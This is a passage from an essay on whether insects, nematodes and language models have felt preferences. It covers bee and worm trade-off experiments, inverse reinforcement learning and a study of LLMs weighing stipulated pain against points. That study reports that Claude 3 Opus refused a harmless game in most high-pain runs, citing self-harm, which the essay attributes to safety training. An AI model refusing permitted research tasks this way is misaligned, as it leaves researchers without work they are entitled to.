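Some of their best evidence comes from hungry fruit flies. Flies normally jump away from damaging heat, but hungry flies do so less. Flies without heads still jump, but hunger no longer affects their response. The basic response therefore lies outside the brain, while the adjustment for hunger depends on it. Neurons that release a substance called leucokinin seem to carry the adjustment, and some of them run from the lower part of the insect brain to the nerve cord. After a jewel wasp stings a cockroach in the same part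 of the brain, only a stronger stimulus will make the cockroach try to escape.

Insects have no genes for the opioid peptides and receptors that mammals use for this purpose, so any control they have must depend on other chemicals. One candidate is GABA, which quietens nerve cells in both insects and mammals. In *Central GABAergic neuromodulation of nocifensive behaviors in bumble bees*, Pasquini, Brouwer and colleagues (2025) report that gabapentin, a drug prescribed for nerve pain, reduced bumblebees' defensive reactions to a harmful stimulus. The same kind of stimulus increased the activity of *GAD1*, a gene involved in making GABA, in the bees' brains. Sedation is a worry with such drugs, because a drowsy bee would also defend itself less.

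Descending control would explain why some insects carry on as usual after severe injuries. A male mantis goes on mating while the female eats him, which sceptics have cited as a sign that insects feel no pain. Gibbons and colleagues reply that he may be suppressing his reaction because his body nourishes his offspring. But a male that felt nothing would behave the same way. Testing this explanation would require comparing him with a male that has the same injury but is not mating. Without that comparison, both reacting to an injury and failing to react would count as evidence that insects feel pain.

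Controlling nociception also differs from controlling pain. Gibbons and colleagues acknowledge that some situations change how much pain people report without changing their reflexes, and others do the reverse. An insect's brain may therefore weaken its jump without weakening any feeling. The same caution applies to the title of the 2022 bumblebee paper. A bee that goes to a hot feeder for better sugar may register the heat at full strength and accept it, in which case her nociception has not changed.

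### Do bees have moods?

Some researchers look for signs of feelings in how an animal interprets something ambiguous. People in a good mood tend to expect good outcomes, so a bee in a good state might too. *Shared feelings?*, a 2026 commentary, describes an experiment in which bumblebees learned that a maze of one colour held 50% sucrose in the right arm, while a maze of another colour held 30% sucrose in the left. The experimenters then showed them a colour in between. Bees that had just drunk extra sucrose were more likely than the others to try the arm that had held 50% sucrose.

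Bad treatment has the opposite effect. In *Physically stressed bees expect less reward in an active choice judgement bias*, Procenko, Read and Nityananda (2024) trained bumblebees to link two colours with high and low rewards in different chambers. When the bees were then shown colours in between, the physically stressed ones went to the high-reward chamber less often. Two of the three researchers are the critics of the heat experiment, so their objection to it does not come from a general refusal to look for emotion-like states in bees.

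Earlier versions of the test had a serious flaw, because they measured only how quickly or how often a bee approached one place. *Do Insects Have Emotions?* argues that a surprise drink of sucrose may simply increase a bee's appetite, making her more willing to accept doubtful options. In *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, bees that had received a reward responded more to an ambiguous stimulus but less to a novel one, which general optimism would not predict. Making the bee choose between two places addresses the appetite problem, since a hungrier bee would hurry to either, but it does not show that she feels good. Even without any mood, a bee that has just found unusually sweet food may reasonably expect more of it, and stress may lower that expectation.

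### Adamo's objections

The biologist Shelley Adamo, who wrote a 2014 paper with Sneddon, Elwood and Leach on how to assess pain in animals, doubts that insects feel pain. Her best-known argument compares insects with robots. Engineers can build a robot that protects a damaged part, learns to avoid what damaged it and balances the risk of damage against other goals, yet few people think such a robot suffers. If an insect's behaviour is no more complicated than that, the behaviour alone gives little reason to think the insect suffers.

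The argument applies to the bumblebees. A robot could store one number for each colour, raise it after good sugar, lower it after heat, and usually go to the colour with the higher number. It would use hot feeders more when the alternatives were poor, including in the memory test. One more line of code would produce an interaction. The dispute over the statistics therefore matters less for sentience than its length suggests, because a significant interaction would rule out a fixed penalty for heat, but an unfeeling machine could still produce it.

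Gibbons, Sarlak and Chittka respond to such comparisons by pointing to insects' emotion-like states and how much they can learn. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks insects act only on instinct, but it doesn't refute Adamo's point, because machines also learn well.

Her evolutionary argument is that nerve cells take a lot of energy to grow and run, and that insects have been under strong pressure to keep their brains small. Natural selection should then favour the way of avoiding damage that uses the least energy, and nociception combined with learning may be enough. This is a useful corrective to Elwood's reasoning that crabs are likely to feel pain because it would help them, since a helpful trait will not evolve if a substitute does the same job with less energy. But her argument assumes that feeling requires extra nerve cells, and nobody knows whether it does. If feeling is simply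 what certain kinds of evaluation are like for the animal doing them, a bee that already compares heat with sugar might need no extra nerve cells to feel.

Adamo also doubts that insect brains have the right connections for pain. Human pain involves large networks that link sensation, emotion and memory in both directions, and she thinks the corresponding links in insects are too sparse. This resembles Key's argument about fish and has the same weakness, since researchers have not established which connections pain requires. But it deserves more weight for insects, because their brains, unlike those of fish, don't share the human brain's basic plan and can be compared with it only by what their parts do.

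### What bees and ants can be said to want

Bumblebees clearly meet the condition of central processing, because they combine what they have learned about colour, sugar and heat before they land. The evidence from headless flies supports the same conclusion for insects more widely. The other condition bees convincingly meet is choice by remembered value. The critics accept that bees choose this way, and the finding does not depend on whether heat and sugar interact.

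Bees probably weigh heat against sugar by degrees, but the evidence for this is less secure. Average visits to the hot feeders rose as the sugar in the alternatives got weaker. This meets the condition, but a fixed penalty for heat would meet it as well as a flexible one. To show that individual bees weigh by degrees, experimenters would have to test each bee with several sugar contrasts and several temperatures.

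None of these experiments shows that bees represent what they want. In the memory test, bees flew to feeders that held only water. This resembles Fred asking for the wrong box, but the colour itself might have become attractive, without the bee representing sugar. An experimenter could find out by adapting the rats' devaluation test. After training, the experimenter would make 40% sucrose distasteful to the bee somewhere else, then see whether the bee avoided its colour on her first visit back. A bee that had only learned to value the colour would go to it as before.

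There is less evidence for ants, mostly because Vorjans and colleagues were asking a different question. Their ants prefer 32 °C to room temperature and room temperature to 38 °C, but that is a behavioural preference, which even a bacterium can have. The case for felt valence in bees rests on several kinds of evidence, each of which can be explained without feeling. The bee experiments make it reasonable to take the possibility of pain seriously, as Gibbons and colleagues urge for laboratories and conservation, but those experiments alone leave pain well short of probable.

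## Nematode worms: a trade-off made by a few neurons

The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped the connections between them. Yet it crosses a dangerous barrier more readily when it is hungry or when the smell of food on the other side is stronger. Researchers have traced a trade-off in the worm from the sensory neurons to the movement, whereas they know little about the circuits behind the bumblebee's choice between heat and sugar. The worm shows how simple the circuit for a trade-off can be.

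### A ring of fructose

In *Neural Architecture of Hunger-Dependent Multisensory Decision Making in C. elegans*, Ghosh, Sanders and colleagues (2016) drew a ring of fructose solution, one centimetre across, on a plate of agar. The solution was strong enough to kill a worm by drying it out. Outside the ring they put two tiny drops of diacetyl, a chemical that worms cannot eat but whose smell usually means food is near. They waited five minutes for the fructose to soak in, placed ten worms in the middle, and counted how many got out within 15 minutes. They ran each condition at least five times.

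| Fructose in the ring | Diacetyl outside | Time without food | Worms that left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 moles per litre | No | None | About 30% |
| 2 moles per litre | Yes | None | About 80% |
| 3 moles per litre | Yes | None | Almost none |
| 3 moles per litre | Yes | 1 hour | About half |
| 3 moles per litre | Yes | 5 hours | More than half |

Fifteen minutes without food made no difference. Diacetyl had no effect on mutant worms that lacked the receptor for it, so the smell must have drawn the others out. In earlier studies with a toxic copper barrier, hungry worms were also more willing to cross.

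Nearly a third of the worms left the weaker ring even with no odour to attract them, because worms tend to disperse. After five hours without food, more worms left the stronger ring without diacetyl, so long hunger seems to make them more likely to disperse in general. One hour without food did not have this effect on normal worms, so the one-hour result is better evidence that hunger changes how a worm responds to odour and fructose together.

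Ghosh and colleagues say that weaker diacetyl drew fewer worms out, though they do not show the figures. More diacetyl does not always draw out more worms, however, because it repels them at high concentrations. Koh, Bokman and colleagues (2025), in *The C. elegans gustatory receptor homolog LITE-1 is a chemoreceptor*, found that this avoidance depends on LITE-1, a protein that worms also need to avoid blue light.

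### From the smell to the movement

The circuit that Ghosh and colleagues describe works as follows.

1. A pair of neurons called AWA detects diacetyl, and another pair, ASH, detects the concentrated fructose.
2. Both pairs send signals through other neurons to a pair called RIM. Diacetyl makes RIM less active and fructose makes it more active.
3. When RIM is active, the worm tends to back up and turn. When RIM is quiet, the worm tends to keep going forward. ASH can also trigger a retreat directly.
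4. RIM releases a chemical called tyramine, which makes ASH more sensitive to fructose. ASH then excites RIM more strongly, and the loop reinforces itself.
5. Hunger quietens RIM. Less tyramine reaches ASH, the fructose has less effect, and the worm is more likely to cross.

Ghosh and colleagues tested this account by interfering with the loop at several points. Fed worms that could not make tyramine, or that lacked the receptor for it, left the stronger ring about as often as normal worms that had gone an hour without food. Restoring the receptor in ASH alone made the worms that had lacked it cautious again. When they silenced RIM in fed worms, about half got out, and an hour of hunger made no further difference. Adding tyramine to the plate made hungry worms as cautious as fed ones. These results are strong evidence that the loop explains the effect of one hour's hunger. Longer hunger also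 works through other pathways, which Ghosh and colleagues did not identify.

Signals about odour, fructose and hunger therefore come together in the worm's nervous system before it moves, which is enough to count as central processing, though they do not all meet in one place. *GABAergic motor neurons bias locomotor decision-making in C. elegans* reports that diacetyl also acts through the motor neurons to weaken a repellent's effect on AVA, a neuron that drives backward movement. RIM is not needed for every trade-off. In *Molecular and cellular modulators for multisensory integration in C. elegans*, worms had to choose whether to leave a patch of food when a repellent smell was nearby, and they left normally even with RIM and a neighbouring pair of neurons silenced.

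Tyramine can also have the opposite effect. *Disexcitation in the ASH/RIM/ADL negative feedback circuit fine-tunes hyperosmotic sensation and avoidance* tested worms with glycerol, which also dries them out. Worms without tyramine avoided glycerol more than normal worms, apparently because tyramine from RIM normally makes another sensory neuron less active. The fructose circuit is therefore only part of how worms deal with such threats, and a diagram of three pairs of neurons would be a poor guide to their behaviour in general.

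### A sum with invented numbers

Brown and Birch describe the worm's choice as a weighted sum of signals for and against going forward. Let *d* be the strength of the diacetyl signal, *f* the strength of the fructose and *g* the sensitivity of ASH, and suppose that the worm crosses when

S = 2*d* − *gf*

is greater than zero. The numbers in the table are purely illustrative, with *g* at 1.5 in a fed worm and 1 in a hungry one.

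| Odour (*d*) | Fructose (*f*) | State | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Fed | 2 − 3 = −1 | Turns back |
| 2 | 2 | Fed | 4 − 3 = 1 | Crosses |
| 2 | 3 | Fed | 4 − 4.5 = −0.5 | Turns back |
| 2 | 3 | Hungry | 4 − 3 = 1 | Crosses |

The worm crosses the weak barrier when the smell is stronger, stops again when the barrier is stronger, and crosses even the stronger barrier when it is hungry. Real worms are less predictable because RIM's activity fluctuates from moment to moment, so a higher S would make crossing more likely but not certain. If graded weighing means only that more of one thing offsets more of another, the worm meets that condition too.

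Hunger multiplies the fructose signal in this sum, so hunger makes more difference when the fructose is stronger. This is an interaction, like the one between heat and sugar that Read and Nityananda required the bumblebees to show. The worm's circuit could produce a similar one between odour and fructose, because diacetyl quietens RIM, which reduces the tyramine and so weakens the fructose's effect. An interaction may therefore need only a feedback loop. If so, Read and Nityananda's test would have to depend mostly on their other requirement, that the animal rely on internal representations.

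Ghosh and colleagues also built a computer simulation of AWA, ASH, RIM and two motor neurons. They adjusted it until the simulated worms left the ring about as often as real fed worms. When they inhibited the simulated RIM, the simulated worms behaved much as hungry ones do, although they had not fitted the model to data on hunger. Few people would think this program wanted to reach the diacetyl. The simulation worked only if tyramine built up and faded over several minutes, which Ghosh and colleagues describe as a form of memory for danger.

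### The smell of food and the food

Nobody can yet rule out that this worm is sentient, so Brown and Birch reject the argument that trade-offs are no evidence of sentience because even the worm makes them. Some researchers have taken its behaviour as a sign that it feels something. Brown and Birch ask instead how the worm produces the trade-off, and whether that kind of mechanism gives any reason to think it feels.

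Brown and Birch give some weight to how few neurons are involved, but do not treat the number as decisive, since even one neuron can contain complicated machinery. In this case, a simple circuit diagram explains the behaviour without any such machinery. Only two pairs of neurons drive the worm towards airborne smells, so one smell can interfere with the detection of another, and in some situations the worm's choices are inconsistent. Brown and Birch note that all animals make inconsistent choices in many situations.

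More importantly, they argue that nothing in the circuit seems to represent food. Diacetyl attracts the worm directly. Natural selection favoured worms that approached it because they usually found something to eat, but the worm need not register that connection. Similarly, hunger makes the worm less sensitive to fructose but, as far as anyone can tell, does not make it value food more.

In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, a worm that got through the ring found a drop of diacetyl but no food. If Brown and Birch are right, the worm neither wanted food nor believed that any was there, so its behavior only resembles Fred's mistake about the boxes. An AI that tried to infer the worm's goal from its path would have no basis in this circuit for choosing between "food" and "the smell of diacetyl", so it would not know which to provide.

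Brown and Birch think a trade-off is better evidence of sentience when it draws on representations of the world, as the hermit crab's judgement of its shell seems to. They also give weight to trade-offs that integrate information across several senses or over time, affect attention and memory, or involve a fast central response that takes over as the threat grows. They conclude that the trade-offs of rats, iguanas, fish, hermit crabs and bees have some of these features and that the worm's have none.

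"None" seems slightly too strong. The worm combines two senses, and tyramine carries the effect of past fructose forward by several minutes. Brown and Birch probably mean combining information into an overall picture of the animal's situation, and the worm's response to the ring gives no evidence of that. But if one slow chemical can carry information over time, integrating information over time is weak evidence by itself.

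### Seven ways to produce a trade-off

The table applies Brown and Birch's seven mechanisms to a thirsty rat that turns back from a sweet drink because the tunnel is too cold.

| Mechanism | What happens in the rat | Does it involve feeling? |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious deliberation | It considers how the cold and the drink feel, along with anything else it knows, and decides | Yes |
| Automatic affective competition | It feels or remembers both, and the stronger feeling wins without deliberation | Yes |
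| Attention capture | The cold and the drink compete before either reaches consciousness, and it feels only the cold, which drives it out | Yes |
| Affectively learned habit | Discomfort and pleasure on earlier trips trained it to turn back, and it need feel nothing now | Yes, in the past |
| Unconscious capture | An unfelt drive to escape the cold suppresses an unfelt drive to drink | No |
| Unconsciously learned habit | A reward signal that it never felt trained it to turn back | No |
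| Fixed decision rule | It inherited a rule that settles what to do at each temperature and sweetness | No |

Brown and Birch give the hungry worm as an example of unconscious capture, because lack of food suppresses its sensitivity to harmful stimuli. They allow that an animal might combine several of these mechanisms or use one not on the list.

Some of the mechanisms are easier to tell apart than others. A habit should appear only after practice, so an experimenter can look for it by comparing early and late trials. Attention capture should make an animal worse at a demanding task it does at the same time. But unconscious capture might look the same in this test, since the two differ mainly in whether the animal feels the winning state. The two kinds of habit might be hard to tell apart for the same reason.

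To get further, researchers would need to know whether trade-offs are associated with consciousness. They could check whether species that make trade-offs also tend to show other proposed markers of consciousness, such as trace conditioning (learning to link two events separated by a gap in time) and reversal learning (adjusting when the good and bad options are swapped). Brown and Birch say that nobody yet knows how closely these abilities are correlated across species.

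Another approach would be to compare conscious and unconscious trade-offs in people, but this would be hard because researchers have no reliable way to separate conscious feelings from unconscious ones, and they dispute whether unconscious feelings exist. The view that the worm's trade-off is unconscious therefore rests on how simple the circuit looks. That simplicity is a good reason to doubt that the worm feels anything in the ring, but nobody has shown in any animal that a circuit of this kind works without feeling.

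### Brembs and the courting fly

Brembs uses the worm to question behavioural criteria in general. He argues that once the circuit is known, the worm's weighing of hunger against the risk of drying out "reduces to a single inhibitory synapse". That misdescribes what Ghosh and colleagues found, because RIM has no synapse onto ASH and its tyramine strengthens ASH from a distance. The correction barely weakens his argument, since a chemical feedback loop is still very different from what most people mean by weighing up a risk.

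His other example is the courting male fruit fly. Cazalé-Debat, Scheunemann and colleagues (2024), in *Mating proximity blinds threat perception*, put males with immobile virgin females and passed a shadow over them to mimic an approaching predator. When the shadow came a few seconds into courtship, the males stopped at once and ran or froze. It was less likely to stop them after two minutes of courtship, and even less likely after four. Males that were already mating ignored it.

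Early in courtship, visual neurons detect the shadow and activate other neurons that release serotonin. The serotonin inhibits the neurons that keep courtship going. Experimenters could make a male keep courting despite the threat by silencing the visual neurons, or make him stop without any threat by activating them. As he gets closer to mating, rising dopamine inhibits the visual part of this pathway, so the shadow has little effect on the rest of his brain.

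This supports Brembs's interpretation of the late stage of courtship, since the male has largely stopped detecting the danger he seems to accept. After he has transferred his sperm, he ignores the shadow, but heat shocks can still interrupt mating. A filter on his vision explains this better than a decision to mate whatever the danger, though he might instead stop because heat is the more serious threat.

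Brembs's wider prediction about behavioural criteria does not follow, since human choices also depend on neural circuits. A pocket calculator still adds even though an engineer can explain every step by its circuits. Studying a circuit can, however, show that we have misdescribed a particular behaviour.

In Technology Networks' *Male fruit flies will choose sex over safety*, Scheunemann compares the flies to a climber who disregards dangerous weather because the summit is close. The researchers do not yet know whether people have a similar dopamine filter. If people do, and it made the climber less aware of the storm, we would no longer say that she weighed the storm against the summit, but we would still say that she weighed the forecast against the climb that morning, provided she had thought about both and could have stayed in bed. A circuit would have produced her morning decision too,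 but by comparing the two options.

Birch does not seem to have published a reply to Brembs, but his paper with Brown suggests a good one, that learning how an animal produces a trade-off improves the marker. The drawback is that nobody knows the circuit for most animals, so evidence from their behaviour may turn out to be weaker than it looks. If someone found that expecting good sugar stops a bumblebee from sensing heat, her visits to hot feeders would no longer be good evidence that she accepts the heat in exchange for the sugar. Her choice of feeders by their remembered colours would still need an explanation that involves learning.

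### A maze, a new smell and an electric shock

The worm may be less simple than it appears in the fructose ring. Al‐Asmar and Pérez‐Escudero (2022), in *How many neurons does it take to tell left from right?*, discuss an experiment by Gourgou and colleagues, who put single worms in a T-shaped maze with food in one arm and later tested them without the food. To return to the arm that had held food, an animal would ordinarily have to recognise the junction and know which way it was facing, which would be difficult for a blind worm.

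*Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* reports that 71% of the worms that had found the food turned to the same side again. Three-quarters of these also crawled along the same surface as before, either the floor or the wall. This suggests that they remembered something about what they had done, which may be simpler than remembering where the food was, since an animal can repeat a route without a mental map.

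Some worms may also simply tend to turn left. They would find food on the left and then turn left again whether or not they had learned anything. Evidence from mutants makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. According to *The dopaminergic system of Caenorhabditis elegans*, worms that lack *cat-2*, a gene they need to make dopamine normally, behaved like other worms during training but were less likely to choose the correct arm afterwards. Losing the gene should not have affected a mere turning bias. Worms therefore probably learn which way to go, which would be a modest case of choice by remembered value. Brown and Birch mention that the philosopher Irvine considers this kind of spatial learning crucial for a trade-off to be evidence of sentience. But nobody has shown that worms use it when they trade odour against danger. In the ring, they seem to respond to the fructose as they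 meet it.

Worms can also learn to like a smell. In *Insulin Signaling and Dietary Restriction Differentially Influence the Decline of Learning*, briefly starved worms ate in the presence of butanone, an odour that normally attracts them only weakly. Afterwards their attraction to it rose by about 0.6 on an index of movement towards a smell. If every worm went to either the odour or a neutral spot, a rise of that size could increase the share choosing the odour from half to four in five. The change occurred only if the food and butanone were present together, so the worms were learning to associate the two.

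So the worm learns some of its attractions, but a learned attraction need not involve a representation of food. The food may have made butanone attractive in itself, just as a colour may become attractive to a bee without reminding her of sugar. An experimenter could find out by adapting the rats' devaluation test. The worms would first learn to link butanone with one strain of bacteria, and that strain would then make them ill with no butanone present. If they avoided butanone when they next encountered it, that would be much better evidence of a represented preference than any number of crossings of the ring.

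There is less work on whether worms learn to anticipate injury. *Fear conditioning in invertebrates* reports that most experiments on aversive learning in worms concern starvation, whereas fruit flies and sea slugs have learned about electric shock. In *Electric shock causes a fleeing-like persistent behavioral response*, which examined how long the effect of a shock lasts, worms on a patch of food received an alternating current for five seconds. They moved two to three times faster than before and kept this up for more than a minute after the current stopped. Brown and Birch add that the worms ignored food during this time.

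*Tracking AC Electric Stimulation–Induced Persistent Locomotion Behavior in the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* explains that a short shock is useful because nothing outside the worm keeps the response going once the shock ends. The earlier paper found that the response lasts, varies with the strength of the shock and has what its researchers call "negative valence". That paper suggests that the response may reflect "a form of emotion, akin to fear".

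If emotion means an internal state with those properties, the worm may well have one. But valence in that sense is about what the animal avoids, and does not imply that anything feels bad to it. Chemicals called neuropeptides control how long the response lasts, much as slow changes in tyramine make a worm in the ring more cautious for several minutes. Shocks also have a lasting effect on rthe spinal cords of rats when these are isolated from the brain, so a lasting effect does not by itself require a brain. The shock experiment shows that the worm does more than flinch, but there is still very little evidence that it feels anything when it flees.

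## Inferring preferences from behaviour, and whether unfelt ones count

An AI could not ask a worm or a rat what it wants, so it would have to infer this from what the animal does. AI methods that infer what an agent wants from its behaviour are called preference learners. The best-known kind is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program starts with a reward function, which gives a number to each situation or action, and learns by trial and error to earn a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with recorded behaviour and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour makes sense. In early work, researchers recorded an expert flying a radio-controlled helicopter, estimated the rewards that would explain how the expert flew, and trained a program to fly by maximising them.

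### A reward function for a worm

*Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* (Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to the worm *C. elegans*. A worm that has grown up with plenty of food at one temperature later moves towards that temperature, but moves away from it if it went hungry there.

The researchers raised worms at 20 °C with food, then put 80 to 150 of them on a plate that had no food and was cooler at one end than the other. They used three temperature ranges: 14 to 20 °C, 17 to 23 °C and 20 to 26 °C. In all three, the worms gathered near 20 °C. A camera system tracked them for an hour, so the researchers could tell what temperature each worm was experiencing at each moment and how fast it was changing.

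1. Describe each moment by a state *s*, consisting of the temperature and its rate of change. The worm's position is left out because a worm cannot tell where it is on the plate.
2. Specify how the worm would move if it did nothing to steer, *p*(*s*′|*s*). Yamaguchi and colleagues assumed that it would keep going in roughly the same direction, with some random wobble.
3. Assume that the worm gains a reward in each state, pays a cost for steering, and balances the two as well as possible.
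4. It follows that the worm moves from *s* to *s*′ with a probability proportional to *p*(*s*′|*s*) × e^*v*(*s*′), where *v*(*s*′) is the reward, less steering costs, that it can expect from *s*′ onwards.
5. Find the values *v* that make the recorded movements most probable, while keeping the values of similar states similar.

In an invented example, a worm that didn't steer would be equally likely to get slightly warmer or slightly cooler. If real worms get warmer 73% of the time, the method gives the warmer state a value 1 higher than the cooler state's, because e/(e + 1) is about 0.73.

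For fed worms, the recovered function was highest at a steady 20 °C. It was higher for warming when the worm was below 20 °C and for cooling when it was above. It was also higher for staying at any constant temperature, which matches the worms' known habit of crawling along lines of equal temperature. For starved worms, the function was lower at 20 °C than at the temperatures around it. Simulated worms that followed the fed worms' function gathered near 20 °C, as the real ones had.

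This is a good summary of how the worms move, but Yamaguchi and colleagues also say that it identifies "which states are pleasant and unpleasant" for the worm. The calculation doesn't support that claim, because its third step assumes that the worm is pursuing rewards, and the method then turns every departure from unsteered movement into a difference in value. A marble in a bowl would also get a value function, highest at the bottom, if the researcher left gravity out of its unsteered movement. The team used 1,000 scrambled versions of the temperature records to rule out random wandering, but a reflex would also pass that check. A preference learner will produce a result for a worm whether or not the worm wants anything, so the result is not evidence that it does.

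Another of the team's results shows a further difficulty. Worms without a pair of temperature-sensing neurons called AFD moved towards the cold, and their recovered function rose as the temperature fell. Perhaps these worms had come to prefer the cold, or perhaps they were still seeking 20 °C but could no longer tell which way to go. The method cannot test the second possibility, because it assumes that the worm steers as well as it can.

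### Goals and errors

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this difficulty is general. It divides an agent into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the agent's skills, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, *p*(*R*), such as an animal always taking A when it could take A or B.

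| What the animal's rewards favour | How its planner works | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| A | Takes the better option | Takes A |
| B | Takes the worse option | Takes A |
| Neither | Takes A whatever the rewards are | Takes A |

For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function. This is true because one possible planner ignores rewards and always produces the observed behaviour. Watching the animal for longer does not help, because the result holds even if the observer knows what the animal would do in every situation.

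Preferring the simplest explanation of an animal's behaviour does not rule out absurd ones. An explanation in which the animal always takes the worse option reverses both the rewards and the planner, which makes it only a couple of minus signs longer than the original. One in which the planner ignores rewards is at least as simple as either, because it contains the behaviour and little else. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce an explanation, and find that the absurd explanations are among the simplest. They also argue, less formally, that a realistic account of a human being would be much longer. That argument may not apply to worms, whose realistic account could be short, but the problem of the reversed signs applies to any animal.

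Guessing wrong could have serious consequences. Whatever an AI does, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the maximum possible. If it had to give the animal either A or B and assumed nothing about the animal's competence, it could do no better than toss a coin.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what agents tend to want or what counts as a mistake, and that behaviour alone cannot supply them. Some of these assumptions are easy to defend for animals. A species that reliably sought out injury and avoided food would have died out, so we can usually rule out a planner that takes the worse option when survival is at stake. Natural selection is a less reliable guide to exactly what an animal wants, and an AI can't use it to decide whether to give a worm food or the smell of diacetyl.

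The experiments on rats and crabs also depend on such assumptions. In the devaluation test, researchers assume that illness makes rats want a food less. Because we know about the wax, we say that a hermit crab with waxed claws makes a mistake when it rejects a suitable shell. Evidence from the nervous system can also help, since the proof concerns only what an agent does and not how it does it. But someone who traces a circuit still has to decide which parts of it to call goals and which to call errors.

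### Agent or device

Before looking for an animal's goals, an AI might ask whether it makes sense to describe the animal as having any. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, propose a test based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining something by its mechanism and explaining it by its beliefs and desires. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so physics explains it better. For a thermostat, "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near 20 °C" are about equally simple. The Go-playing program AlphaGo includes a network that picks moves without looking ahead. A full description of that network would be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

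The test compares two families of explanation for a system's behaviour, devices and agents. A device follows a rule that links its latest input to its next action. An agent has a goal and pursues it rationally, with occasional errors. *D* is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over the devices, and *G* is the same average over the agents. If the two families are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent, given the behaviour, is *G*/(*G* + *D*).

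Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each move by a device depended on the triangle's last move and what was in front of it, while each agent headed for one of the balloons.

| What the triangle did | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 900 to 1 |
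| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would do | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

Neither family explains the random path well, and it counts as a device only because the test has to pick one.

For some animals, this test would be a useful check on intuition. Hershberger's chicks kept running after a food bowl that moved away from them, which fits the rule "run at the bowl" better than the goal of eating. With an ordinary bowl, the rule and the goal predict the same movements, so the test needs situations where their predictions differ. A fed worm on a temperature gradient is probably a borderline case, like the thermostat.

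The verdict also depends on which explanations the observer thinks of in advance. In another trial, the triangle set off for the magenta balloon but changed course and went to the green one. The test overwhelmingly favoured an agent if the observer allowed agents to change goals, and a device if not. An observer who assumed that each rat had a single fixed goal might therefore classify a rat as a device if it stopped eating and went to drink. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and present their probability as relative to the observer.

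Classifying an animal as an agent also wouldn't show that it represents its goal. "It maximises hosts" could describe a parasitoid wasp's behaviour briefly and well even if the wasp only follows an inherited rule. The test avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem only by assuming that agents are fairly rational, and it doesn't measure feelings. At best, an AI could use it to judge when attributing goals to an animal is a good way to predict its behaviour.

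### Language models and stipulated pain

A similar question arises when a system without a body makes trade-offs. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), Keeling, Street and colleagues, including Birch, gave a simple game to nine large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The model chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points, and its instructions were to get as many points as it could. In one version, the prompt said that choosing 3 would also bring a moment of pain, rated from 1 to 10 or described in words from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". In the other, it said that choosing 2 would bring a moment of pleasure. The team ran every prompt 50 times. When the prompt mentioned neither pain nor pleasure, all nine models chose 3 every time.

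On the numerical pain scale, three models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+) mostly chose 3 when the pain was slight and mostly gave up the extra point when it was more severe. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each additional point of pain multiplied the odds of choosing 3 by about 0.06. At that rate, a two-point increase in pain takes a model from choosing 3 about 94% of the time to about 6%. The rats traded cold for sweetness much more gradually. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided even the mildest pain. Only some models gave up points for pleasure, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never did.

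Training may explain part of this. Claude 3 Opus refused to play in about three-quarters of the runs with a threat of "extremely intense" pain, and in one refusal it said it would not encourage self-harm even hypothetically. Keeling and colleagues suspect that safety training taught some models to avoid any mention of pain, which would hide any weighing they might otherwise do.

Command R+ avoided pain described as "extremely intense" but went back to choosing 3 when the pain was "excruciating". Keeling and colleagues think the model did not register that "excruciating" was meant to be worse. The pain in this game exists only as a description, whereas an electric shock can affect a crab that doesn't understand a description of it.

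Keeling and colleagues warn that their experiment is not a test for sentience, and that it is weaker evidence of sentience than an animal's behaviour is. One reason is that an animal's trade-off can show that its brain combines information from different senses, whereas a language model in this game only combines pieces of text. Another is that similar behaviour is better evidence of a similar cause when the underlying machinery is also similar. Feelings help to produce trade-offs in people, and rats have a midbrain and a cortex that resemble ours, so their trade-offs probably come about in a similar way. A language model has no such brain structures, so the same behaviour could easily have a different cause.

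Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a rat that feels pain has a 90% chance of making a particular trade-off and an unfeeling rat has a 30% chance. Observing the trade-off then triples the odds that the rat feels pain. A language model has learned from human writing, in which people put up with mild pain and avoid severe pain, so it might make the same trade-off without feeling anything. If a feeling model would make it 90% of the time and an unfeeling one 85% of the time, observing it raises the odds by only about 6%. Bees fall somewhere between these cases, because their brains are very unlike ours but they have not learned their behaviour from human writing.

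Keeling and colleagues argue that nobody understands in detail how large language models process information, so it is hasty to say the experiment provides no evidence on the grounds that these models work nothing like brains. A model might have internal states that motivate it as pain does, or it might only represent how pain motivates people and use this to imitate them. Keeling and colleagues suggest looking inside the models to find out, much as biologists study an animal's nervous system alongside its behaviour.

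Several teams have built on this work. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) extended the game to rewards and penalties that do not use the words "pain" and "pleasure". *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) looked inside a model to find out whether it encodes how good or bad an outcome is, where it uses that information to choose, and whether altering the encoding shifts the choice. *The Pain Axis* (2026) claims that language models represent harm to themselves and act on that representation.

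Findings like these could show that a model does more than react to alarming words, but not that it feels anything, because altering an internal signal can also change a nematode's choice. Ghosh and colleagues did this by giving tyramine to hungry worms.

### Must a preference be felt?

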